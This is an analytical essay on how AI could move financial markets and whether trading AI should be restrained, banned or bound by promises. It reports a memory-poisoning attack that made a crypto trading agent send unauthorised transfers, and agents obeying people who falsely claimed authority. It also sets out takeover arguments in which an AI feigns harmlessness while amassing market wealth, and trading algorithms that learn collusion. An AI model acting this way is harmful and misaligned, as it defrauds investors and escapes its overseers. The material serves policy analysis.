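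The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that reacted to the post together. It does not break down the trades, so the share that came from algorithms is unknown, and nothing in its account suggests that an AI wrote the post. The episode is good evidence that one small account can move a very large market, but weaker evidence about AI, which would mainly make such posts easier to produce and harder to recognise.

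Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, worries about "financial deepfakes", which are AI-generated images, videos, recordings or text that look authentic and mislead investors, such as a fabricated report of a company's success. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises his argument that anyone with a laptop or a phone can now make these fakes for free and use automated accounts to spread them. If they become common, he expects investors to lose confidence and take their money out of the market.

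The summary opens with an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon and puts the resulting stock market losses at $500 billion within minutes. Totals like this can make a small move look large. A 1% fall in a $50 trillion market is a paper loss of $500 billion, which disappears if prices recover. Investors who sold near the low are left with a lasting loss, and those who bought from them gain.

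Poisoning can also work slowly. The AFM cites an analysis by the company Profound of 680 million citations in AI answers, which found that Google's AI Overviews cited the discussion site Reddit more often than authoritative sources. Someone could therefore influence a trading system by planting posts on a popular forum that an AI model summarises for it. This is the AFM's inference, not a recorded attack. But researchers have demonstrated a related attack on agents that trade cryptocurrency. They inserted malicious instructions into an agent's stored memory, and the agent then made unauthorised transfers as though they served its original aims. The instructions stayed in memory and kept affecting its actions.

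The false signal could even be a price. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, described a well-known experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image-recognition system classified it as a gibbon. He asked whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or deliberate, could flip a trading model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A human supervisor would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or found something real in the prices.

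Some false information spreads without anyone intending to deceive. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, told the Atlanta Fed session about AI-driven social media content that misread a Nike warranty and led people to take two-year-old shoes back to the company's stores and ask for a refund. He gave no figures, but the anecdote illustrates how an AI can impose costs on a company without anyone trading its shares. A commitment that covered only deliberate lies would not apply to cases like this.

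### The same advice to many investors

Suppose 1,000 investors each ask an AI about a share, and each buys or sells 100 shares on the strength of the answer. If the answers are independent and equally likely to favour buying or selling, most of the orders cancel out. The typical net order, measured as one standard deviation, is 100 × √1,000, or about 3,200 shares. If the trades of any two investors have a correlation of c, the typical net order of N investors becomes

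100 × √(N + N(N − 1)c).

If 1,000 investors each buy or sell 100 shares and their decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, the typical net order is about 31,800 shares, ten times what it would be if they decided independently. By the square-root rule of thumb, the price would move about three times as far. If the investors always agreed, the net order would be 100,000 shares. A weak tendency to agree is therefore enough to matter, and no individual investor would notice it.

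In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, applied this concern to AI agents in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She argued that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from their original ones. She was describing what could happen once trading firms use such agents for more than research and other low-risk tasks.

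Hall explained in his 2024 speech why firms might end up with similar models. He imagined a neural network, "Val", that trades on its estimate of what assets are worth. If Val does better than human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave the market. Once firms agree on the best design, they have little financial reason to pay for a different one. Human traders differ partly because none can take in all the relevant information, and models that can read everything would lack this source of variety. As more money follows the same strategy, firms must borrow more to keep up their returns, so a shock hurts them more.

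Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. The Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue of the fund when it nearly collapsed in 1998. Hall called his view an intuition, said the outcome was "not guaranteed", and allowed that new AI models might make markets more diverse at first and less so later. Firms could keep some variety by training models on different data or for different time horizons.

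Jakubowski reported that Hall, who warned of collusion in November 2026, also thought autonomous agents could amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the supply of waiting orders that lets others trade without moving the price much. If many agents withdrew their orders at once, even a modest sale would push the price down sharply.

Direct evidence on language models is mixed, partly because "herding" can mean two things. An investor may copy other people against her own information, or may make the same trade because she reasons from the same material. Language models seem less prone than people to copying. When economists gave them a classic laboratory test of herding, the models relied mainly on their own private information and less on what earlier traders had done. However, an explicit instruction to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. People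 who connect an agent to a brokerage account will often give it that instruction.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports broadly similar results from experimental markets. Language models based their trades more on fundamentals (what an asset can be expected to pay) than human volunteers did, and they did not create the large bubbles that humans do. Their written strategies also varied less than the humans' did. These results are reassuring about bubbles driven by excitement, but less so about the risk that thousands of agents read the same bad news and decide to sell. In a different simulation, where investors choose whether to withdraw their money, language models held varied beliefs and coordinated poorly, so how alike the models behave depends on the task.

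Kedrosky described a more alarming result to the Atlanta Fed session. In his simulation, adaptive AI systems watched whole markets and responded to profitable opportunities in real time. Once they made up about 6% of the market, or even less, behaviour converged quickly and a series of crises followed. He presented this as experimental work, and a threshold like 6% depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions about how the systems react to one another, so regulators cannot use it to determine at what level a real market becomes unsafe.

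In a second simulation, Kedrosky's team gave language models seven thinly disguised versions of major financial turning points, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to stay calm in serious crises and overreact to trivial events. Kedrosky attributes this to their training text, which reflects what people think, and people predict worst at turning points. Investors who consulted such models might make the same mistakes together, all holding on too long and then all selling at once.

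Alpha Arena compared different models, so it could not show how similarly users of the same model would trade. The simulations planned in Project Logos may help answer this. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) page, the project launched in June, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. Breeden said the work would examine which features of an agent's design could cause herding, and whether markets need an emergency way to stop faulty agents.

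Herding can also damage a company without any trade in its shares. Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was concerned that widespread use of autonomous systems could make deposits, as well as investments, move faster. If many customers' agents read the same report about a bank and moved their savings that afternoon, the bank could run short of cash before its managers or regulators could respond.

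A trading ban would stop AI agents from trading for their users, but it would not affect people who ask a chatbot what to buy and then place the order themselves. Much of that advice falls outside financial regulation in the UK. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that tools that give general information without individual recommendations are entirely unregulated.

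### News about AI products

An AI can move the share price of a company it has no dealings with, just because investors learn what the AI can do. A share's price depends on profits many years away, so a small change in expectations has a large effect. A standard formula values a share at D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the yearly dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $5, a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $100. If a new AI product leads investors to expect growth of only 2%, the value falls to about $83, although the company's current sales and profits have not changed.

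At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its Claude Cowork assistant to legal work and other office tasks. On 3 February, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and software, lost about 16% of its market value in one day. Shares in RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which have similar businesses, fell by more than 10%. Investors were already worried that AI would take business from software companies, so the release was probably the trigger for the fall, not its only cause.

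A similar shock had hit chip makers a year earlier, in January 2025, when the success of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek led investors to question how many expensive chips AI developers would need. Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, lost about 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, in a day.

These falls were much larger and lasted longer than most spoofers could cause, but they are examples of influence rather than abuse. The products existed, the developers announced them publicly, and investors could judge how the products would affect other companies. Some investors may have judged badly, and Thomson Reuters' shareholders lost money, but nobody deceived them. Prices are supposed to reflect news about competition. A developer that promised never to affect another company's share price could hardly release a useful product.

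The same announcement can become abusive if the developer lies in it or if someone trades on it in advance. The AFM lists false or exaggerated claims about AI ("AI-washing") among the risks to investors. An employee who knows the release date and shorts an affected company's shares beforehand may be insider dealing, and a developer that invests in its customers' rivals has a conflict of interest. A commitment on product news should therefore cover the accuracy of announcements and trading by people who know about them early. It would apply to the developer and its staff, because an announcement can move prices without the AI doing anything.

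### Votes and board decisions

Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and mergers. A large fund may hold shares in thousands of companies, too many for its staff to study each proposal in depth, so funds have long bought voting recommendations from specialist firms called proxy advisers. AI can now do part of this work. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using outside proxy advisers for its votes at American companies. It said it would instead use an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, to analyse company data and make recommendations to its portfolio managers.

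An AI model can sway a shareholder vote when many investors follow its advice. Suppose a merger needs a simple majority, everyone votes, and investors who hold 30% of the shares follow the same model's advice to approve it. The merger will then pass unless more than about 71% of the remaining votes go against it. If the model has misread the terms, its mistake could decide whether the merger happens. An error in an in-house system affects only the shares one manager holds, but an error in a model that many managers use could do more harm than any one of them would expect.

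In 2024, International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. This shows that the system had a formal role, but not that it changed any decision. Similarly, JPMorgan's announcement does not show that AI changed any votes. American funds publish how they voted, but those records do not show whether a manager followed software's recommendation, overruled it or would have voted the same way without it. To measure AI's influence, a researcher would need the recommendations as well as the votes.

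Companies also use AI to decide how to talk to investors. The AFM cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies use generative AI to analyse transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, and to predict analysts' questions and refine prepared remarks. Bloomberg offers its customers AI summaries of those calls, so one model may help write the remarks that another summarises for traders. Better preparation is legitimate, but a company could also test its remarks on such models and, without saying anything false, reword them until the summary leaves out bad news.

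A system that advises a board also sees confidential plans. The AFM notes that AI agents have accidentally disclosed sensitive information and have accepted instructions from people who falsely claimed authority. An adviser with either flaw could reveal a planned takeover to someone who then trades on it, which would enable insider dealing without the AI placing an order. A commitment for systems in this role therefore needs a duty of confidentiality.

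Share prices can also affect companies, because managers and lenders use them to judge a company's prospects. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed session that he and two colleagues had found that analysts' short-term earnings forecasts for American companies had improved over time, while their forecasts for two or more years ahead had become worse. They linked the change to the spread of alternative data (information from outside company accounts and market prices), which mostly helps to predict the near future. If AI strengthens this tendency, companies with slow-growing projects may find it harder to raise money. A conduct restraint would not prevent this, because there would be no manipulation to prohibit.

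### What a trading ban would reach

| Route | Who benefits | Does anyone intend the price move? | Would a ban on AI trading reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Anyone who traded ahead of the report; often nobody if it began as a mistake | Sometimes | It would stop AI systems from trading on the report, but not from writing it |
| The same advice to many investors | Investors who trade before the others or take the other side | Usually not | Only where agents place the orders themselves |
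| News about AI products | The developer, its customers and investors who foresaw the change | Usually not; it is a side effect of competition | No |
| Votes and board decisions | Whichever shareholders, managers or bidders the decision favours | Someone intends the decision, but not necessarily the price move | No |

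## Whether an AI should be bound: the case for and against

A trading ban would not affect most of an AI's indirect influence, so the case for binding an AI rests mainly on the orders it places itself. For those orders, developers, firms and regulators can rely on existing law alone, prohibit named abuses, or bar the AI from some or all markets. One bank might reasonably use all three approaches: existing law for the program that splits its large orders, a prohibition on named abuses for a learning system that picks trades, and a trading ban for an assistant that reads confidential merger files.

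### Relying on existing law

Filippo Annunziata, who teaches financial markets law at Bocconi University in Milan, thinks the European Union already has most of the rules it needs. In *Trading bots are evolving*, Butler quoted him as saying that two EU laws "shouldn't be revised": the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), which prohibits insider dealing and manipulation, and MiFID II, a directive on investment firms and trading venues. In *AI and Market Abuse Regulation* (2024), he wrote that the existing regime "works quite well" for algorithmic trading. MAR expressly covers manipulation by algorithm, and MiFID II places duties on the firms that use algorithms and on the venues that admit them.

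Annunziata (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Abuse Regulation*, checked this view against three situations. The first is careless design. In 2012 a badly configured system at the American firm Knight Capital sent uncontrolled orders to the market, at a cost of about $440 million. MiFID II's controls respond to accidents of this kind. The second is deliberate abuse, where a person builds or alters an algorithm to manipulate the market, and MAR's prohibitions and penalties apply in full. The third and hardest is an autonomous agent that develops a manipulative strategy nobody asked for. Annunziata calls the current rules "mostly insufficient" for this situation. Investigators may be unable to work out how a complex system reached a decision. Liability also falls on people and firms, not on code, and may depend on proof of intent.

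His concession covers one of the main reasons for going beyond existing law, which is that abuse can arise without anyone intending it. The simulated speculators learned to restrain competition and exploit bubbles without being told to do either. The AFM warns that self-learning models can unintentionally manipulate markets when developers define their targets too narrowly or set weak guardrails. Butler described a scenario in which social-media bots promote a story about a company, an investor's automated adviser trades in step with them, and the investor profits without knowing about the scheme. Alessio Azzutti, who teaches law and technology at the University of Glasgow, told her that this is still a hypothesis. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, called AI manipulation "a realistic concern" but had no specific information or statistics showing it was already happening.

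The lack of known cases is a fairly weak reason to wait, though a defender of existing law could cite it. Algorithms that learn to collude send no emails and hold no meetings, as Goldstein pointed out to Butler, so the usual evidence would be missing even if such collusion were common.

Some legal scholars therefore want more than Annunziata does. Azzutti's *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposed new liability rules, more central powers for ESMA and rewards for private "bounty-hunters" who help enforce MAR. In another article, Azzutti argued that the EU AI Act's duties for providers of "high-risk" systems may be better than MiFID II's duties for firms that use trading algorithms. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) argued that lawmakers designed MAR for humans and rule-based programs, and that self-learning systems challenge its core principles. For example, it is uncertain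 whether the law should treat a firm as having inside information when its self-learning system trades on that information.

One model can also act through many accounts. Suppose a flaw leads a model to place a misleading order once in every 10,000. An agent that sends ten orders a day for one customer would place a misleading one about every four years of trading, and no investigator would pursue it. If 100,000 customers each use the model this way, it places 100 misleading orders a day. Penalising the customers one by one would do little, while the developer could fix the flaw for all of them by changing the model.

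But a badly chosen restraint would also apply to every account. If a developer told its model to stop trading whenever prices fell by 5%, all 100,000 agents would withdraw at once, when the market most needed buyers. The number of accounts is therefore a good reason to bind the model, and also a reason to test whether the restraint would cause herding.

### Prohibiting named abuses

Annunziata would leave the EU's prohibitions as they are but add a requirement that firms using trading algorithms build in a mechanism that stops the algorithm when there is a reasonable risk of manipulation. The firm could assess the mechanism itself, though Annunziata would prefer an outside expert to certify it. He is the best-known opponent in these sources of revising the rules, yet he supports something close to a conduct restraint, and his disagreement with its other supporters is narrower than his remark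 to Butler suggests.

He argues that the checks now in use come either too early or too late. Firms test algorithms in a protected environment that may differ from the real market, while monitoring often finds the damage only after it has happened. A block inside the algorithm would act just before the algorithm places an order. He thinks it would also make liability easier to settle, because evidence that an algorithm kept trading when it should have stopped would strongly support a finding of manipulation.

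*Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, the paper behind Poelzig and Dittrich's article, explores a milder version of this idea for insider dealing. Poelzig and Dittrich ask whether MAR could support a "compliance by design" defence, which would reward a firm for building lawful conduct into its system rather than order it to do so.

The broadest reason for a conduct restraint is that trust in prices is a public good. Any number of people can rely on an accurate price without using it up, and many of them, such as lenders, may never trade. Someone who damages that trust suffers little of the harm. Suppose a spoofer makes $5,000 a day in a stock that trades ten million shares a day. If market makers widen the spread by one cent to protect themselves, other traders pay half a cent more for each share, or $50,000 a day in total. The AFM describes a future in which trust breaks down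 and public markets lose their role in supporting the economy, although it does not expect anything so extreme within ten years.

Critics object that the terms of such a restraint are too vague for a machine to follow. EU law does not define manipulation in numbers, and spoofing depends on the trader's intention. Annunziata replies that researchers have studied the main forms of manipulation for decades and described them in economic and statistical models. He argues that if nobody could express these patterns precisely, authorities could not detect them with conventional surveillance either.

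His reply is only partly convincing, because surveillance can tolerate more mistakes than an automatic block. Suppose one order in 1,000 is abusive, and a block catches 95% of abusive orders while wrongly stopping 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will stop 95 abusive ones and 999 honest ones, so about 91% of the orders it stops will be honest. Surveillance staff can review such a list and dismiss most of it, but a block stops orders before anyone can review them. This is a reason to limit the restraint to clear-cut abuses and leave doubtful cases to people.

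Annunziata also considers the objection that a self-learning system may fail to keep up as regulations change. He answers that the rules against manipulation have stayed much the same for decades. He accepts that there may also be technical barriers, which need more research. His answer deals with changes in the law, but a learning system may also find a harmful strategy that no existing list of abuses includes.

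### Keeping AI out of markets

Barring AI systems from trading at all avoids most of the difficulty over definitions, since a broker can see whether an account has traded. The most serious argument for a ban comes from writers concerned with highly capable AI rather than market abuse. They fear that such a system could use markets to gather enough money to escape human control, and that it might do so through honest trades alone.

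The argument begins with the claim that money and other resources are useful for almost any goal. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that has to clean a factory and is more likely to succeed if it can obtain supplies. Researchers call the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AI systems with very different final goals are likely to adopt some of the same subgoals, including acquiring resources and preserving themselves.

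The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which would earn the money to pay for a takeover. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. In his takeover scenario, the AI also prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless. If an AI did this, years of honest trading would be poor evidence of what it might do later.

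Later writers explain how an AI could turn money into influence. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, notes that wealthy people have long gained power by lobbying politicians with selected information and by funding misleading research and media reports. Autonomous systems that controlled enough resources could do the same, leaving the people nominally in charge as figureheads. An AI that controlled enough of a company's shares could also gain influence more directly, by voting to replace its directors. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, which restates Bostrom's argument, adds that the wealth might belong to the AI's human allies. A ban on accounts under an AI's control would then miss some of that wealth.

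*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models mathematically how an AI could gain power over others. The AI can spend resources on better ways of getting resources from others, which range from new forms of trade to violence. It begins with the weakest people and uses what it gains from them to take from stronger ones. Under certain conditions it ends up with everything. But Gans also argues that the AI might stop itself, because gaining this power may require delegating the work to other AIs that it might not be able to control.

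It is much less certain whether trading could support this kind of growth. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), accepts that money helps an AI seek power, but says that how much it can get depends on its starting position and abilities, and on the constraints and competition it faces. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* disagreed on this point. One feared that an AI trading shares could gather trillions of dollars. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become so dominant. A third noted that the scenario requires the AI to be much better than its competitors.

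Price impact is another obstacle. Suppose an AI can reliably predict that a share will rise by 0.5%, and that the share typically moves 2% in a day. By the square-root rule of thumb, an order for a fraction q of the day's volume raises the price by 2% × √q. The AI should keep buying until it has pushed the price up by 0.5%, which happens when q is 1/16, or about 6% of the volume. If $100 million of the share changes hands each day, the order comes to $6.25 million. On average, the AI pays two-thirds of the final impact, or about 0.33% above the starting price, so its profit is about 0.17%, or $10,400, before the cost of selling.

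If the AI had the same advantage in 1,000 such shares on each of 250 trading days, it would make about $2.6 billion a year. That is far less than the trillions the first reader feared, even though the calculation assumes a remarkable ability to predict prices. An AI could earn more in larger markets or by other means.

Abstention could even make a very capable AI more dangerous if it removed a lawful way of getting what the AI wants. In Thompson's model, an AI that cares nothing for people needs zinc and can either buy it or steal it. Stealing is best for the AI if nobody punishes it, but buying is better than stealing and being punished. Suppose buying is worth 6 to the AI, unpunished theft 10, and punished theft −10. If p is the chance of punishment, theft is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, on average. The AI will therefore buy the zinc if p is above 20%. If it cannot buy zinc and gets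 nothing by obeying, p must be above 50% to deter it from stealing.

These numbers are only illustrative, and Thompson's AI buys raw materials instead of speculating in shares. An AI that could not trade securities might have other honest ways to obtain resources. But the example is a reason to limit how much money an AI can control without human approval, rather than ban all economic activity.

### What abstention would cost

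Annunziata rejects a general ban on algorithmic trading because he thinks it would restrict economic freedom, slow technological development and interfere with competition. He compares reviving the idea to trying "to bring a mummified corpse back to life". A more specific economic objection is that keeping informed traders out of a market makes its prices less accurate.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed why accurate prices depend on people who profit from mispricing. Suppose a share costs $100, and an analyst could spend $1 million to find out that it is really worth $110. If the price already reflected everything anyone could discover, it would be $110, and the analyst would earn nothing from the research and would not do it. But if nobody did the research, the price would not reflect its findings, and the research would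 be profitable again. Prices must therefore be wrong often enough for analysts to recover the cost of their research.

In their model, a risky asset pays u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can know ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can still learn something about θ from the price, because informed traders buy when θ is high and push the price up. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so uninformed traders can't be sure whether a high price is due to a high θ or a low supply. As more traders pay, the price reveals more about θ, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when traders do equally well whether they pay or not.

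If some but not all traders pay, the accuracy of the price is

A = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

A is the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals, a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of research, and n is the variance of θ divided by that of ε. Suppose n is 1, which means that research can predict half the variation in what the asset pays. If ac is 0.1, then A is 1 − (1.221 − 1), or about 78%. If the cost of research falls by half, ac is 0.05 and A rises to about 89%. An AI that can read company accounts more cheaply than a human analyst could raise A in this way, and the market would lose that improvement if every such AI abstained.

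The formula also shows when abstention would barely reduce the accuracy of prices. It does not include the number of informed traders, because that number adjusts until paying for information is no better than not paying. If one developer kept its model out of the market and others could do the same research at the same cost, they would take its place, and prices would be as accurate as before. Accuracy would fall a lot only if the abstaining AI did much better or cheaper research than everyone who remained.

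Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for a particular example, with normally distributed payoffs and one form of risk aversion. They also assumed that traders compete, which the speculators in the collusion experiments learned not to do. Letting more AI systems trade will therefore have the effect that the formula predicts only if they compete. A conduct restraint might help ensure that they do, while still allowing the AI to use its research. Spoofing and false reports add no information to prices, so much of the objection to abstention is an argument for a conduct restraint.

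Making prices more accurate does not justify every informed trade. An AI that advises on a merger would probably make the share price more accurate by trading on what it knows, but that would be insider dealing, so it should not trade those shares.

### When rivals do not hold back

A firm that restrains its AI may lose business to a firm that does not. Suppose two firms trade in the same market, and each decides whether to restrain its system. If both do, they earn 10 each. If only one does, it earns 5, and its rival, which uses abusive tactics, earns 12. If neither does, each firm's false signals mislead the other, other investors leave, and the two firms earn 6 each. In the table, the first number in each pair is what Firm A earns.

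| | Firm B restrained | Firm B unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrained | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| Firm A unrestrained | 12, 5 | 6, 6 |

Without a penalty, Firm A earns more by abandoning restraint whatever Firm B does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if Firm B is restrained, and 6 instead of 5 if Firm B is not. The same is true for Firm B, so both abandon restraint and earn 6, although they could each have earned 10. This is the standard prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not remove the problem, because a careful firm's restraint can reward a careless one. If only Firm A holds back, it earns 5 instead of 6, while Firm B earns 12 instead of 6.

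Suppose an unrestrained firm faces an expected penalty of E, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the rival is restrained, the firm earns 10 with restraint and 12 − E without it, so restraint is better if E is more than 2. If the rival is unrestrained, the firm earns 5 with restraint and 6 − E without it, so restraint is better if E is more than 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If E is 3, for example, an unrestrained firm earns 9 instead of 10 against a restrained rival, and 3 instead of 5 against an unrestrained one.

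An expected penalty, E, between 1 and 2 is not enough. If E is 1.5, a firm earns 10.5 by breaking its restraint when the other keeps to it, but only 4.5 when both break it. Each firm then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the likely result is one careful firm and one careless one. The penalty itself must be above 4 if authorities catch half of all abuse, and above 20 if they catch one case in ten.

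The calculation holds only if both firms face the penalty. If Firm A makes a voluntary promise and only firms that promise can be punished, Firm B still earns 12 by taking advantage of Firm A. The objection about careless rivals is therefore strong against voluntary promises by a few firms, but much weaker against a rule that applies to every firm.

Firms that meet repeatedly might keep holding back without an outside penalty, like the cartel in the collusion experiments. By the same calculation, holding back is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least (12 − 10)/(12 − 6), or one third, and each firm can tell when the other cheats.

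The threat of an outside penalty must also be credible. In Thompson's model, people punish the AI only if punishing it leaves them better off than letting the theft go. If they won't punish it, the AI predicts this and steals. A regulator might similarly decline to spend $2 million investigating a manipulation that cost investors $500,000. When the same AI system commits hundreds of small abuses through different accounts, the regulator has more reason to act if it can treat them as one case.

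### Which option fits which system

Existing law is a reasonable choice for programs that follow fixed rules. A person chose those rules, so authorities can usually treat the program's abuses as deliberate or careless acts by that person or firm. Annunziata's position is strongest for these programs, and a separate commitment would add little.

The risk of unintended abuse is a reason to restrain the conduct of learning algorithms that choose their own trades, especially those trained to maximise profit. Language-model agents need the same restraint, and because many accounts can share one model, there is reason to apply it to the model as well as to each user. The need to protect trust in prices supports restraining any system that places orders or publishes market information, even if it never trades. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument supports allowing all of these systems to do honest research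 and trade on it. The two-firm game supports applying the restraint to competing firms together.

Abstention suits a narrower group of systems. An AI with access to a company's confidential plans should not trade that company's securities, even if its trades would make prices more accurate. The argument about money and influence supports a wider form of abstention, or a firm limit on capital, for a future system that can consistently beat other traders and control large sums without supervision. It gives little reason to ban an agent that manages a few thousand dollars for a customer, as long as its developer reconsiders the question as the model becomes more capable and controls more money.

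## Who makes the promise: the AI, its developer or its user

Once a firm or regulator decides to restrict how a trading agent behaves, someone has to promise that the agent will comply. That could be the AI, the developer that trained it, or the user who connects it to a market. These three control different things and face different temptations, and outsiders can check on some of them more easily than on others.

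### What makes a promise credible

A promise is worth relying on if it passes three tests. Whoever makes it must be able to keep it (ability), must still have a reason to keep it when a chance to break it comes (incentive), and must leave enough evidence for someone else to check whether it was kept (verification).

Suppose a trading firm promises a pension fund not to buy shares just before the fund does. The firm lacks the ability to keep the promise if one of its programs can see the fund's orders and trade on them without the staff noticing. It lacks the incentive to keep it if the fund's next order is so large that the profit from trading ahead of it would cover any fine. The fund can't verify that the firm kept the promise if the firm could buy through a broker that the fund doesn't know about.

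A sincere promise can still fail the incentive test, because the giver's interests may change. Let b be the gain from breaking the promise, p the chance of getting caught, F the fine, and R the value of the business that the giver would lose once customers found out. Keeping the promise pays as long as

b ≤ p × (F + R).

If p is one half, F is $400,000 and R is $1.6 million, the firm keeps its promise as long as the temptation is no more than $1 million. If the temptation starts at $10,000 and doubles every year as the firm grows, it reaches $640,000 after six years, and the firm still keeps its promise. After seven years it is $1.28 million, and the firm does better by breaking the promise, even though it has never broken it before.

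### A promise from the AI

A language model may well promise not to manipulate the market if a user asks it to, but that promise is not a contract. Contracts bind legal persons, meaning people and organisations that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. An AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing that a court could take. If an AI agent accepts a broker's terms on a user's behalf, the contract is between the broker and the user.

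Rules that a developer trains into a model are the nearest substitute. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses this document to create training data and to rank the model's responses. The constitution includes some absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but relies more on principles than on rigid rules. A principle of honesty could cover spoofing, provided the model recognises a series of cancelled orders as a kind of lie.

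Anthropic also wants Claude to apply some of these rules to Anthropic's own requests. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage from Claude's constitution in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The passage compares this to an employee's refusal to break antitrust law. A model with that disposition might refuse to manipulate a market for its own developer. But Anthropic writes the constitution and runs the training, so it could remove the rule.

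OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks the instructions a model receives. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. "Comply with applicable laws" was one of the platform rules, so a user's instruction to spoof should not override it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents must often fill in details the user left out, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. For example, "Sell my shares at the best price you can get" leaves out whether fake buy orders are acceptable.

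Writing such a rule does not guarantee that the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. Training a model to follow the rule therefore makes abuse less likely, by an amount that has to be measured, but it falls short of a promise on the test of ability.

When an AI makes a promise, it is also unclear who has promised. A company stays bound when its staff leave because it remains the same legal person, but an AI has no comparable continuity. If one user extracts a promise from a model in conversation, the copies that serve other users have no record of it, and the copy that made it may lose it when the conversation ends. Rules trained into the model reach every copy, but further training can weaken them, and anyone who downloads an open model can deliberately train them away. When the developer releases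 a new version, the old version's good conduct is only indirect evidence of how the new one will trade. A duty can survive these changes if it rests on the developer, who would have to carry the rule into each version and test it again.

### Ways for an AI to bind itself

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, surveys mechanisms that might let more capable AI systems make binding commitments without a court. It deals mainly with commitments between AI systems, but the mechanisms and their weaknesses also apply to commitments to people.

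One mechanism is for each system to read the other's code. In the two-firm game, each firm earned 10 when both held back and 6 when neither did. Suppose each firm must hand its trading to a program, and each program can read the other before it acts. Firm A submits a program with the instruction "hold back if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise, do not". If Firm B submits the same program, both earn 10. If Firm B submits anything else, Firm A's program trades without restraint and Firm B earns at most 6. Firm B therefore does best by submitting the same program, and both hold back without a regulator. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

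The method works for a program short enough to read. A modern language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them how it will behave. Comparing two models number by number is possible, but even a harmless update would break the match. A system could also pass inspection after arranging for something else to break the promise, such as a second program that places the forbidden orders. One reader of the essay suggested that two neural networks could each test a copy of the other in imagined scenarios to see whether it would betray them. This avoids reading the numbers, but it covers only the scenarios that someone thinks of.

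A far more capable system could instead act as arbitrator, inspecting the others and vouching for them. If rivals built it together, none could secretly bias it. It would be expensive, and worth building only if the gains from trust exceeded the cost. It might also fail to understand the systems it inspects. The essay notes that scientists still cannot explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, so an observer can be vastly more intelligent than a brain and still not understand it. A reader objected that scientists know which of the worm's neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas an arbitrator would know the strength of every connection in an AI's network. An exchange has an easier task, since it can judge an agent by its orders without knowing how the agent reached them.

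Automatic devices are easier to trust because they are simple and predictable. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. But such a device cannot enforce a complicated promise, and it may react badly to events its builders did not foresee. In a market, a device can enforce "no order above 1,000 shares" but not "no order that gives a false picture of demand".

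A principal can also delegate to an agent with different goals. If a company tells its manager to stay in a market at any cost, rather than to maximise profit, a new competitor will believe it will fight. A trading firm could reward an agent for buying close to the day's average price instead of for making money. This would remove some of the incentive to manipulate the market, though an agent judged on its buying price might still spoof to lower it. Outsiders would also have to verify what the firm really rewards.

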